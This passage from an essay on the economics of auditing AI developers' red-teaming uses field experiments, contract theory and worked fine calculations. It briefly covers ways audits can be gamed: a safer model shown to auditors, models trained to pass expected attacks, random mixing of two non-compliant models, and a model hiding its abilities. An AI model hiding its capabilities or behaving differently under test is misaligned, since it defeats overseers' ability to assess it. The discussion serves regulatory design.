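A mandate already required each road-building team to explain its spending at an open village meeting and win the meeting's approval before receiving the second and third instalments of its grant. About a quarter of the money still disappeared. Usually only 30 to 50 people came, most of them from the village elite, because Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without an invitation and the village head normally decided whom to invite.

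Olken tried to make these meetings more effective. In one group of villages, his team distributed 300 or 500 invitations before each meeting. In another, it attached an anonymous comment form to each invitation, and someone read a summary of the answers aloud at the meeting. Invitations alone raised attendance by about 15 people, or 40 percent, and made villagers more likely to discuss possible corruption. Adding comment forms also made serious action, such as replacing a supplier or demanding money back, more likely, but it remained rare.

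Missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 points on average, and the change was never statistically significant. Audits therefore appear to have reduced missing spending more than improving the required activity did, but the estimates are imprecise. For invitations alone, the estimated reduction in missing road spending was 2.1 points, with a standard error of 3.5, so the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of 9 points, as large as the effect of the audits, to an increase of almost 5. The experiment also can't measure the effect of the meetings themselves, because every village had to hold them.

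The invitations did reduce one kind of theft. Missing wages fell by 14 to 22 points, depending on the analysis, but missing materials didn't change, and materials made up a much larger part of the budget. Better information probably doesn't explain this, since villagers' suspicions matched problems with materials more closely than problems with wages. Olken suggests that workers came to the meetings to defend their own pay, while nobody had as strong a personal reason to complain about missing gravel. Similarly, if a rule made developers publish their red-team reports, business customers might complain about flaws that damaged their own products but have less reason to press developers about dangers to the general public.

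### Does an audit have to be a surprise?

The Indonesian villages knew months in advance that auditors would come, and they stole less. In Chile, predictable inspections had little or no effect. These results are compatible because vendors in Chile could sell illegal fish on days when they knew inspectors wouldn't come, and the fish was gone before the next inspection. A road remains after it is built, so the Indonesian auditors could inspect it and its accounts whenever they arrived. They covered the whole project, so the builders had no unaudited stretch where they could safely use less gravel. The builders could still give jobs to their relatives, which the auditors didn't check.

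An AI audit could work with advance notice if doing too little testing leaves evidence that the developer can't fix in time. The regulator could require developers to keep complete attack logs and a copy of the model from each stage of testing, in a form that nobody can alter later. If it then announced that it would audit every exercise, a developer that had spent two weeks on attacks couldn't make them look like months of work. But if auditors judge an exercise by watching it or interviewing the staff, the developer can assign its best people to the days when it expects a visit. In that case, the regulator should not reveal in advance when it will visit or which exercise it will audit.

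## What can be penalised when effort cannot be observed?

An auditor can't observe how hard a red team worked, so any fine has to depend on evidence of effort, which will sometimes be misleading.

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out which evidence is worth using. In his model, a principal sees an outcome, x, that depends partly on an agent's hidden action, a, and partly on luck. The principal may also see a second signal, y. That signal adds nothing if the probability of each combination of x and y has the form

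g(x, y) × h(x, a)

The action then appears only in h, which doesn't contain y, so a principal who knows x learns nothing more about the action from y. Holmstrom proved that in every other case, a contract that uses y can leave both sides better off than one that ignores it. For audits, this informativeness principle means that a signal belongs in the penalty rule if it gives the regulator information about effort that the other signals don't.

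A penalty for thin effort can be based on a log of the attacks if earnest and thin red-team exercises tend to leave different logs. It can't be based on whether a red-team report exists, because the 1-million-dollar exercise also produces one.

Information about luck can also be useful. In Holmstrom's example, a repairman's effort affects how long a machine runs, but the machine may also break because of a part he doesn't control. The owner should pay him more if that part turns out to be the cause. Similarly, before fining a developer for missing a flaw, an auditor should find out whether anyone knew of that kind of attack at the time.

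Holmstrom's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), explains how to set penalties for an agent who chooses between high and low effort. The best contract pays the agent less after results that are more likely under low effort than under high effort, and the penalty grows with the ratio of the two likelihoods.

Even a very noisy signal has some value if it costs nothing to collect and use. But this principle doesn't establish how much value, and *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) points out that it is hard to weigh the benefits of a more precise signal against its cost. A regulator that pays 2 million dollars for each audit has to make that comparison.

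### When earnest work fails the audit

So far, the auditors in the running example have missed some thin exercises but never condemned an earnest one. Suppose they now condemn earnest work in 10 percent of audits, perhaps because some good teams keep poor notes. A developer can then expect some fines whichever exercise it runs, and only the difference between the two rates gives it a reason to do serious work. If q is the rate of false findings, the condition becomes

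a × (d − q) × F ≥ S

Suppose a developer saves 9 million dollars by running a thin exercise instead of an earnest one, and its chance of being audited is 0.25. If audits penalise 60% of thin exercises and 10% of earnest ones, the fine must be 9 / (0.25 × (0.6 − 0.1)) = 72 million dollars to offset the saving. It would be 60 million if audits never penalised earnest exercises. At 72 million, the developer expects to pay 10.8 million in fines for a thin exercise and 1.8 million for an earnest one.

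| Auditors | Thin work condemned | Earnest work condemned | Fine needed (millions) | Earnest developer's expected fine (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false findings | 60% | 0% | $60 | $0 |
| Some false findings | 60% | 10% | $72 | $1.8 |
| Quicker to condemn | 80% | 40% | $90 | $9 |
| Insist on strong evidence | 30% | 1% | $124 | $0.3 |

In this example, the audit works less well when auditors condemn more readily, even though they catch more thin exercises. Auditors who require strong evidence miss most thin exercises but place little burden on earnest developers. A government that can impose very large fines may therefore prefer a demanding standard of proof.

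At the lowest fine that works, an earnest developer expects to pay S × q / (d − q), however often the regulator audits. If the regulator audited every exercise, the fine could fall from 72 million dollars to 18 million, but the developer would still expect to pay 1.8 million. A small company would probably prefer the lower fine, because it would face a 10 percent chance of losing 18 million instead of a 2.5 percent chance of losing 72 million.

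The 1.8 million works like a tax on releasing a model. A developer that expects to earn less than this after paying for an earnest exercise is better off staying out of the market. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) treats this as half of the regulator's problem. In its model, a good rule must make non-compliant companies expect a loss from entering the market and compliant ones expect a profit.

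The regulator could return the money to developers that pass. Suppose it fines a developer 64.8 million dollars for each audit it fails and pays it 7.2 million for each one it passes. Earnest work is still worth 9 million more than thin work, and the earnest developer now expects to break even. Legislators may not want to pay AI companies for passing audits, but cutting their licence fees instead would have the same effect.

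The risk of false findings also encourages defensive paperwork. At a fine of 72 million dollars, an earnest developer gains 180,000 dollars for each percentage point it cuts from its risk of a false finding. It would pay up to 900,000 dollars for documents that reduced the risk from 10 percent to 5. If the documents help auditors recognise good work, some of this money is well spent. But if they also make a low-effort exercise 5 points less likely to fail, the developer has no more reason to work hard than before.

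Accident law may have a similar effect. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains that when courts misjudge how careful people were, people may take excessive care to avoid being wrongly found negligent. This theoretical prediction depends on its assumptions and doesn't show how much defensive work real penalties cause.

### Records and staff time

An auditor of red-teaming could judge the developer's records, the staff time and access it gave to the exercise, the results of a fresh test, and incidents after release.

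Records such as test logs, accounts of computing use and minutes of release decisions can show what the team tried and what managers did about the flaws it found. But they are informative only if a team that tests superficially can't easily produce the same records. A program can fill a log overnight with thousands of nearly identical attacks, and a language model can write a plausible commentary on them. Cross-checks like those of the Indonesian auditors make faking harder, because the attacks in the log should match the computing bills and the flaws in the report should match the engineers' repair requests.

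Staff time and access are closer to effort itself, since they are much of what a developer puts into an earnest exercise. Access is probably harder to fake than staff time, because computer systems usually record who used which version of the model. A developer can assign its experts to the exercise on paper while they work on the next product, or keep them attacking the model long after they have run out of ideas. Penalising low hours would also punish a team that automated its attacks and finished early.

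Interviews can expose some of this padding. An auditor could ask team members separately which leads they dropped and why, since people who did little work will struggle to give detailed answers that agree. Brundage and colleagues propose interviewing staff in safety, security, policy and product teams to compare the company's practices with its written policy.

### A fresh test

An auditor can also attack the model herself and check whether the developer's team had already found the same flaws. In the earlier example, an earnest exercise had an 80 percent chance of finding a serious flaw and a thin one had a 30 percent chance. Suppose the auditor finds three flaws and condemns any exercise that missed at least two of them. If the team's chances of finding each flaw are independent of one another, she will condemn 78 percent of thin exercises and 10 percent of earnest ones. With three flaws,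 she does better than the auditors in the running example, and she doesn't need to know how many hours anyone worked.

The independence assumption is optimistic. If the auditor uses a technique that nobody knew during the exercise, even an excellent team will have missed everything she finds with it. If she uses a well-known list of attacks, a thin exercise based on the same list will have found nearly all the same flaws. Her attacks therefore have to be unfamiliar enough to show whether the team looked beyond the list, but close enough to what was known at the time that a good team could have found them.

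Comparing developers would help separate poor work from bad luck. Holmstrom's lecture explains that other agents' results are useful when they show how much of one agent's result was due to circumstances. If five teams find a flaw and a sixth misses it, the miss is stronger evidence of poor work than if all six had missed it. But he also warns that comparing people who work together can harm cooperation or lead to collusion. Developers would have less reason to warn one another about new attacks if the warnings helped their competitors pass audits.

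Developers can game the test by giving the auditor a safer version of the model than the one customers use, or by training the model to behave well on attacks they expect her to try.

Singh and colleagues describe a subtler method. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rules require a model to fail on fewer than 10 percent of test requests about biology, and likewise for hacking. One model fails on 16 percent of the biology requests and none of the hacking requests, and another does the reverse, so neither complies. If the developer sends each request to one of the two models at random, an auditor who sees only the answers will measure an 8 percent failure rate on each subject, and the service will pass even though neither model has improved.

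They prove that a regulator limited to such outside tests can deter every non-compliant company and keep every compliant one only if the non-compliant results form a closed, convex set. Convexity means that any random mixture of failing models must also count as failing. A checklist that a company fails by missing any one item often doesn't meet this condition. The regulator could tighten the rule to exclude mixtures, but in the example the tighter rule would also exclude an honest developer whose single model failed on 8 percent of each kind of request. An auditor with access to a developer's systems could see whether it was using one model or two.

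### What each depth of access supports

Brundage and colleagues set out what auditors could conclude at each of their four assurance levels. They describe the cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Typical access | What auditors can detect | What they may miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks; several versions of the model through an interface; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policies | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
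| 2 | Months; some access to the model's internal workings; samples of test logs; computing records; interviews | Sloppy safety work; selective reporting of favourable tests | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years; full access to models; continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
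| 4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

A level 1 audit mainly produces evidence about the model. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a three-week evaluation that finds no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A developer that barely tested a harmless model would pass this audit, while one that worked hard on a dangerous model might fail.

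Level 2 is the lowest audit level that could support a fine for superficial work. Auditors at this level rerun some of the developer's tests to check that it ran them as described, look for signs that the model is hiding its abilities, and confirm that they examined the model customers use. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

But auditors at level 2 assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, and a $72 million fine gives it a reason to deceive them. A larger fine could therefore lower the detection rate. Brundage and colleagues suggest higher levels of assurance where companies have strong incentives to cut corners, but they judged in January 2026 that level 3 might not be ready until early 2027, and then only with significant investment.

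They also expect companies to cooperate with auditors and to have a chance to fix problems before the results come out. That is good for safety once an audit has begun, but it weakens deterrence if fixing the problem cancels the penalty. Suppose a developer caught with a thin exercise only has to spend the missing 9 million dollars. If its chance of being caught is 15 percent, it still expects to save 7.65 million dollars by doing thin work first. To have a reason to make the effort before the audit, the developer must face a fine as well as having to fix the problem.

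### When a measurable result can stand in for effort

In some areas, auditors can measure the result well enough to ignore how the developer achieved it. Laws in the EU and China let people ask companies to delete their personal data, but a model trained on the data may still carry traces of it. Machine unlearning reduces these traces without retraining the whole model, though it makes the model somewhat less accurate. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models how an auditor could enforce unlearning.

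The company chooses ε, which measures how much influence the deleted data may still have. At zero, the model is practically indistinguishable from one that never used the data. The loss of accuracy is Gη²/ε, where η is the share of the training data to delete and G depends on the model, so more thorough deletion costs more accuracy. The auditor can't see ε directly. She runs m statistical tests and condemns the company if it fails any of them. Ignoring false alarms, she catches it with probability

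1 − exp(−mε)

Five tests give an auditor about a 39 percent chance of catching a company whose deletion leaves an influence of 0.1, and about a 92 percent chance if it leaves 0.5. A company that fails has to pay a fine and redo the deletion to a required standard.

Because worse deletion is easier to catch, the company always gains something by reducing ε a little further, whereas a platform in Khan and Wright's model of social media had no reason to do more once it was sure of passing. But larger fines and more tests have less and less effect on ε, because each further improvement in deletion reduces accuracy by more than the last. Lin and colleagues also find that an auditor does better by announcing the number of tests in advance, though one that cares a lot about its budget may then run fewer tests and accept weaker deletion.

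Lin and colleagues leave false alarms out of their main analysis, but false alarms matter because a company has to pass every test. In their simulations, each test wrongly fails a perfect deletion about 1 percent of the time. A company that had deleted everything would therefore have nearly a 10 percent chance of failing an audit with ten independent tests. If each test had a 5 percent error rate, the highest they describe as common in statistics, the chance would be 40 percent. Rules that penalise a developer for a single failed test therefore need either very accurate tests or few of them.

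Lin and colleagues calibrated the model on a small program for recognising handwritten digits, so the numbers are weak evidence about leading AI systems. Deletion is also an unusually favourable case because success is clearly defined as matching a model that never used the data. Red-teaming has no such reference point. The closest measure is how often new attacks succeed, which depends heavily on who chooses the attacks.

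### Waiting for incidents

Incidents after release can expose failures that neither the developer nor the auditor thought to test for. But a developer's incident record is weak evidence of its effort. Suppose a serious flaw that the red team missed leads to a known incident within a year 10 percent of the time, and that incidents follow 7 percent of thin exercises and 2 percent of earnest ones. An incident is then fairly strong evidence of thin work, but a year without one is almost no evidence of earnest work, because 93 percent of thin exercises are also followed by no incident.

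If the regulator fined every incident automatically, the fine would have to be 180 million dollars, and an earnest developer would expect to pay 3.6 million. The regulator could instead audit after an incident. Holmstrom showed that information gathered only after a bad outcome can still be valuable, and it costs less to collect. With the detection and false-finding rates from the running example, auditing every exercise that is followed by an incident would raise the fine to 225 million dollars but reduce an earnest developer's expected payment to 450,000. The regulator would also carry out far fewer audits. However, developers would have to preserve their logs for years, and the regulator would do nothing about a thin exercise until someone had been hurt.

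Developers can avoid reporting incidents by monitoring customers less closely, defining an incident narrowly or settling complaints privately. A fine for each reported incident would encourage all three. A regulator could encourage honest reporting by penalising developers less for incidents they report themselves than for those they conceal.

The size of a harm may add no evidence about effort beyond the fact that the harm occurred. Holmstrom's lecture gives the example of burglary insurance. If precautions affect the chance of a break-in but not the amount stolen, the policyholder should pay a fixed sum after a break-in, however large the loss. Similarly, a flaw that a red team missed may cause little damage if a teenager finds it and a great deal if a criminal gang does, but that difference is not evidence of how hard the red team worked.

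### Making developers pay for the harm

The law can avoid judging effort by making a developer pay for whatever harm its model causes. This is strict liability. Shavell explains the logic with an injurer who spends x on care and has a probability p(x) of causing harm h. Under strict liability, the injurer tries to minimise

x + p(x) × h

which is also the total cost to society. The court only has to observe the harm and who caused it.

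Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer would have to pay 1 billion dollars in damages for an accident, and that the probability of an accident is 2 percent after a superficial safety exercise and 1 percent after a serious one. The superficial exercise costs 1 million dollars plus 20 million in expected damages. The serious one costs 10 million plus 10 million in expected damages, so the developer chooses it because it is 1 million cheaper overall. Harris and Raviv (1979) found more generally that a principal gains nothing by monitoring an agent who is indifferent to risk, because a suitable division of gains and losses already gives the agent the right incentive.

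This result holds only if the developer can pay for the losses. If the developer in the example has only 500 million dollars, its expected damages halve, and the thin exercise costs it less in total than the earnest one (11 million against 15 million). Lawyers and economists call this the judgment-proof problem. The same developer could afford a fine of 72 million for failing an audit. Penalties for poor work can be much smaller than damages for a disaster because developers would pay them much more often.

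Victims may also be unable to prove what caused the harm. If a criminal used an AI model to plan an attack, a court might have to decide whether he could have managed without it. When many people each lose a little, suing may not be worthwhile for any of them. If the developer had enough money but only a 50 percent chance of having to pay, it would again prefer the thin exercise. Shavell's remedy is to divide the damages by the probability of liability, but here that would double them to 2 billion dollars, making it even more likely that the developer couldn't pay.

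Rare accidents are also hard to penalise. If each superficial safety exercise carried a 2 percent risk of an accident, a developer could expect one accident in fifty such exercises. The managers who approved the exercise that preceded the accident may have left long before any court case.

Even under liability, someone often still has to judge how careful the developer was. Shavell notes that most accident law uses negligence instead of strict liability, so the injurer pays only if a court decides that it took too little care. The court then needs the same logs and expert opinions as an auditor, and can make the same mistakes. Under strict liability, a developer may buy insurance, and an insurer that can observe the developer's care can charge more for carelessness. If the insurer can't observe it, the developer will typically keep part of the risk, which preserves some of its incentive to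 be careful.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability with regulation by asking who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. AI developers know more about their models than officials do, which favours liability. Liability also costs nothing to run until harm occurs, although lawsuits are then expensive. But developers might be unable to pay for the harm, or no one might sue, which favours regulation, especially for catastrophic misuse.

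*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, also published by Shavell in 1984, finds that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally an advantage. A developer worth 500 million dollars could pay in full for many ordinary failures, such as faulty advice that costs a business customer 2 million dollars. Liability would give it a reason to prevent these failures without an audit, so the regulator could concentrate its audits on work meant to prevent accidents too large for the developer to pay for.

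## What changes when developers differ in how much they value safety?

Most of the fines in the running example are based on a developer whose only gain from earnest work is a lower chance of a penalty. Real developers often gain more, and the amount varies. Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, must each red-team a new model, and an earnest exercise costs each $9 million more than a thin one. Apart from avoiding a penalty, Alder values the earnest exercise at $12 million, for reasons such as customer loyalty and its managers' concern about harm. Birch values it at $5 million and Cedar at nothing.

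When the law requires safety activities but not audits, Alder puts real effort into them, as it would have without the law, while Birch and Cedar do them superficially. The regulator receives similar reports from all three.

If audits are added at the same rates as before, with no false findings, a thin exercise carries a 15 percent chance of a fine. A developer works in earnest if its own valuation plus the expected penalty exceeds 9 million dollars. A fine of 40 million gives an expected penalty of 6 million, which is enough for Birch (5 + 6 = 11) but not for Cedar. At 60 million, the expected penalty is 9 million and Cedar is indifferent, so a slightly larger fine gets all three to work in earnest.

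Raising the fine between these points, say from 10 million to 25 million dollars, wouldn't change anyone's behaviour, because Birch responds only to a fine of about 27 million or more. A government that tried this might conclude that AI developers ignore fines, when about 2 million more would have changed Birch's behaviour.

If auditors make mistakes, a fine large enough to make Cedar work in earnest also costs Alder and Birch money. With the earlier 10 percent rate of false findings, Birch needs a fine of 32 million dollars and Cedar needs one of 72 million. The larger fine raises what an earnest developer expects to pay in undeserved fines from 0.8 million to 1.8 million. Alder bears this extra cost even though it would work in earnest without a fine. The regulator could spare Alder by auditing only Birch and Cedar, if it knew which developers needed the threat of a fine.

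### When a weak audit is worse than none

An audit may also change how much a developer values safety, which the analysis so far has held fixed. Crowding out happens when control or a fine weakens a person's or firm's own motive. Alder's managers may have tested thoroughly because they thought it was the right thing. Once officials start checking, the managers may come to see testing as one more compliance cost and aim only to pass the audit.

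Suppose audits reduce Alder's valuation from 12 million dollars to 8 million. A fine of 5 million adds an expected penalty of 0.75 million, which brings Alder's total incentive to work in earnest to 8.75 million. Earnest work costs 9 million, so Alder switches to the thin exercise. Nobody now works in earnest, and the regulator would have done better not to audit.

The next table extends the example. If audits cut every developer's valuation by a third, Birch is left with 3.3 million and Cedar still has nothing.

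| Fine (millions) | Expected penalty (millions) | Who works in earnest without crowding out | Who works in earnest with crowding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | $0 | Alder | Alder |
| $5 | $0.75 | Alder | Nobody |
| $20 | $3 | Alder | Alder |
| $30 | $4.50 | Alder and Birch | Alder |
| $40 | $6 | Alder and Birch | Alder and Birch |
| $70 | $10.50 | All three | All three |

Crowding out does the most damage when fines are small. A fine of about $7 million is enough to get Alder to make a real effort again, and at about $38 million or more, crowding out no longer changes which developers make a real effort. A regulator worried about crowding out therefore has little reason to give up audits if it can impose large fines, but it may do better with the mandate alone if it can impose only small ones.

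The example assumes that audits weaken Alder's motive but a mandate doesn't. If having to file a report alone reduced its valuation to 8 million, Alder would already be running thin exercises under the mandate, and a fine of 7 million would be an improvement.

It also matters whether the motive recovers after audits end. If Alder's valuation stayed at 8 million after the government abolished a weak audit scheme, Alder would keep running thin exercises. A cautious pilot with small fines could then leave developers less careful than they were before it.

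### Late parents

The best-known evidence of a fine backfiring comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with the children when parents came late. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) recorded late pickups at ten centres for 20 weeks. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (less than $3) for pickups at least ten minutes late. The monthly fee was 1,400 shekels, and a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

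Before the fine, the six centres averaged 8 late pickups a week each. While the fine was in force, they averaged about 16. The centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, and in the last four weeks the average was nearly 19. In the four centres that never had a fine, the average fell from 10 to about 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. The contract with the centre didn't mention any consequence of coming late, so parents may have feared that the centre would eventually do something serious, such as excluding the child. When the centre introduced a small fine, they learned that nothing worse was likely to happen. Alternatively, parents may have seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they shouldn't abuse, until the fine turned it into a service with a price and they bought more of it. The data fit both explanations, and Gneezy and Rustichini say they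 can't reject either.

The two explanations lead to different advice for AI. A developer that runs superficial exercises today may worry about lawsuits, a public scandal or a much stricter law. If a statute set a fixed fine of 5 million dollars, the developer's lawyers could conclude that nothing worse will happen. If that is how small fines backfire, legislators should specify in the statute that repeated failures lead to heavier sanctions, such as a suspended release. If fines instead weaken developers' sense of obligation, the threat of heavier sanctions won't restore it, though it may deter them anyway. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

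*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the earlier study with a record for each family. Late pickups rose again under a 10-shekel fine and were higher still after it ended. The increase was larger in families that had often been late before the fine. This is mildly reassuring about developers like Alder, because it suggests that the fine had less effect on punctual parents. But the report is a short preliminary note, and some punctual parents may have had no use for a later pickup.

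A replication by survey found the opposite effect. *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2020) described the day-care situation to people recruited online and asked how they would behave. Fines reduced the lateness respondents expected of themselves, with very little sign of crowding out social motives. Once the fine was gone, respondents returned to their original answers. People may not predict their own behaviour well, particularly in a hypothetical situation, and the paper acknowledges that a survey isn't a field experiment. Still, the evidence that a fine can increase the behaviour it punishes isn't much to base a law on, because it comes mainly from two small studies by the same pair of researchers.

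### Workers under supervision

Experiments on paid work and similar tasks are closer to an audit than the day-care fine is, because one person checks another's performance. In the laboratory experiment in Falk and Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), one participant could require another to contribute at least a minimum amount or leave the choice open. Many contributed less when their partner set a minimum. Later repetitions with other students mostly confirmed this reaction, but it was usually too weak to cancel the benefit of control.

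*The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* describes a field experiment in which researchers hired students to identify euro coins. The researchers checked some students' work and penalised mistakes. They also recorded punctuality and theft, which the scheme didn't reward or punish. Monitoring improved work quality only when the penalties were harsh, but it made students substantially less punctual whether the penalties were harsh or mild. About 10 percent of students stole, and monitoring didn't change the amount of theft.

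Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of competing tasks could explain the loss of punctuality under harsh penalties, since students who took more care with the coins may have needed more time. It explains the result under mild penalties less well, because the quality of the work didn't improve there. Resentment of being checked is a plausible reason for that result. As in the example with the 5-million-dollar fine, students under weak control did worse than students under none. But the students were temporary workers with a simple task and no career at stake.

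*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) tested whether call-centre employees were "rational cheaters", who shirk whenever they gain more from it than they risk. The researchers varied how closely the employer monitored its staff. A significant fraction shirked more when monitoring was weaker, as the theory predicts, but a substantial proportion didn't seem to respond.

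This result is better evidence for a mixed population than for crowding out. Some call-centre workers resembled Birch and Cedar, while others worked honestly even when checks were unlikely, as Alder does at first. An employer that relaxed monitoring would have seen more cheating on average, but would have been wrong to conclude that everyone was a potential cheat.

### Do firms react like people?

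All of these experiments studied individuals. A firm's reaction depends on where its valuation of safety comes from. Suppose Alder values safety at 12 million dollars, and 10 million of that comes from customers who pay more for a reliable model and from avoiding expensive failures. An audit doesn't make customers less willing to pay. Even if it destroyed the managers' own concern, which accounts for the other 2 million, Alder's valuation would fall only to 10 million, and the firm would still work in earnest. For the valuation to fall to 8 million, at least 4 million must have come from motives that control can weaken.

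An audit could even raise the commercial part, because buyers might pay more for a model that had passed it.

However, individuals still do the testing. Whether a red-teamer follows up an odd result depends partly on whether she cares about it, and managers can't easily replace that concern with a rule. If audits fill her week with forms, the developer may lose some of this voluntary effort. Firms may also be quicker to treat a fine as a price than parents fined for late daycare pickups, because their finance and legal departments routinely compare costs.

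Short and Toffel's study of American industrial plants is closer to the case of AI developers. Self-policing was more common among closely inspected plants and less common among explicitly threatened ones. Routine audits of every developer may therefore cause less crowding out than a threat aimed at one, though the threatened plants may have been different before they were threatened.

### Should developers know what the auditors will test?

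When developers differ, the regulator also has to choose how much to tell them about the audit. An earlier example showed why the regulator should hide which exercise it will audit. It could also audit every exercise but hide which part of each one the auditors will examine.

Suppose an earnest exercise covers ten equally important subjects, such as hacking and biology, and each costs 0.9 million dollars more to cover in earnest than thinly. Alder values earnest work on each subject at 1.2 million dollars, Birch at 0.5 million and Cedar at nothing. Auditors have time to examine two subjects in each exercise. They recognise thin work 60 percent of the time and fine the developer for each subject where they find it.

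If the regulator announces in advance which two of the ten subjects it will audit, Birch and Cedar prepare those two and neglect the other eight. If it draws the two by lot after they have prepared, each subject has a 20 percent chance of selection, so the expected penalty for neglecting any one subject is a fifth of what it would be if that subject had been announced, but it applies to all ten.

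| Fine per subject (millions) | Subjects covered in earnest, announced test | Subjects covered in earnest, unannounced test |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | 14 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| $5 | 14 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| $8 | 14 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

With a fine of 3 million dollars, the unannounced test spreads the threat too thinly across the ten subjects to influence Birch or Cedar, so only Alder makes a real effort. The announced test at least gets Birch and Cedar to cover two subjects each. At 5 million, the unannounced test gets Birch to cover all ten subjects but doesn't influence Cedar. At 8 million, it gets both to cover all ten.

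At the middle fine, which test gets more work done depends on the mix of developers. Each developer like Birch covers eight more subjects under the unannounced test, and each one like Cedar covers two fewer, so the unannounced test gets more work done when there are fewer than four Cedars for every Birch. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, analysed the same choice for police patrols and school exams, and found that announcing the test is better for people who would not respond to a spread-out incentive.

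In practice, subjects also differ in how much danger they account for. If two of the ten accounted for most of it, the regulator should announce that it will always test those two, even though developers would neglect the rest. If it could do more audits, it could also test some of the other eight at random.

Hiding the test also helps when a developer knows which parts of the work are easiest for it and the regulator doesn't. If the scoring rule is published, the developer can put its effort wherever points are easiest to earn. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, show that uncertainty about the scoring leads to more balanced effort but exposes the agent to more risk for the same amount of effort. A small developer might find that risk hard to bear.

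The regulator can tell developers all ten subjects and what counts as earnest work on each, as long as they don't know which two the auditors will pick. But it would have to keep changing its test questions even if the subjects stayed the same, because developers could learn from repeated audits, as the Chilean fish vendors seem to have done.

### Letting developers choose their rules

The regulator could try to learn each developer's type instead of designing one rule for all. In a March 2026 opinion article, *The Economics of Regulating AI*, the economist Roland Fryer argues that AI is hard to regulate because developers' actions and types are hidden. He reports that companies he works with have dropped hiring algorithms because of the legal risk, even though the algorithms chose candidates more on merit than people did. This concern about legal risk is reasonable, since false findings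 can drive out careful developers too.

Fryer's solution is to let each developer choose between light rules, if it opens its systems fully to a certified auditor, and strict liability, if it prefers to keep its secrets. A developer with nothing to hide should lose little from the audit, while one with something to hide should expect the audit to ruin it and choose liability. The regulator can then learn something from the developer's choice that it couldn't learn from a report.

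We can test this on the three developers with invented figures. Under the audit option, opening up to auditors costs a developer 2 million dollars. The auditors examine every exercise and recognise 90 percent of thin ones, and a thin exercise they recognise brings a fine of 60 million dollars. Under the liability option, an accident costs the developer 1 billion dollars in damages. As before, the chance of an accident is 2 percent after a thin exercise and 1 percent after an earnest one.

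| Choice | Exercise | Other expected costs | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit, earnest | $10 | $2 for access | $12 |
| Audit, thin | $1 | $2 for access and $54 in fines | $57 |
| Liability, earnest | $10 | $10 in damages | $20 |
| Liability, thin | $1 | $20 in damages | $21 |

If the developers can pay the damages, even Cedar chooses the audit and works in earnest, because that is its cheapest option. The menu succeeds here even though every developer makes the same choice. A developer that couldn't do good work however much it spent would choose liability, as Fryer intends. But a careful developer with trade secrets would also choose liability if opening its systems cost it more than 10 million dollars, so the regulator would be wrong to treat every developer that did so as dangerous.

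The menu works much less well for small companies. Suppose each developer has only 40 million dollars. Cedar then chooses liability and runs a thin exercise, at an expected total cost of 1.8 million, and Birch does the same. Alder still works in earnest, but it also chooses liability, because its expected damages of 0.4 million are less than the 2 million for access. Since all three make the same choice, the regulator learns nothing from it. Requiring developers to insure themselves or prove that they could pay before choosing liability would solve this problem, if an insurer were willing to cover the risk.

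Ramakrishnan (2026), in the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues more generally that liability alone is inadequate, and in some respects perverse, for the most advanced AI. He is especially concerned because society depends heavily on the developers themselves to discover and reduce the risks. He wants officials or neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate properly before harm occurs. His objection doesn't apply to the audit option in Fryer's menu, but it does apply to the other option, under which a developer would face only liability.

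### When developers honestly disagree about the risk

A developer might also place no value on earnest work because it thinks its model is harmless. This is a serious problem for the menu, because the liability option would attract the developers that most underestimate the danger. Suppose Cedar can pay 1 billion dollars in damages but believes that accidents are only a tenth as likely as they are. It then expects a thin exercise under liability to cost 3 million dollars, compared with 12 million for earnest work under audit, so it chooses liability and runs the thin exercise.

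Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, build their analysis on this kind of disagreement. In the model, each additional user of an AI system causes some harm to everyone else. Let p be what a user will pay, N the number of households, and χ (a number from 0 to 1) the share of one household's harm that the developer suffers itself. The developer expects each user to cause every household harm of h_d, while the regulator expects h_s, which is at least as large. Without regulation, the developer releases the system if

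p ≥ χ × h_d

whereas release benefits society, by the regulator's estimate, only if

p ≥ (N + χ) × h_s

If the government charges the developer for all the harm to households, the developer's condition becomes

p ≥ (N + χ) × h_d

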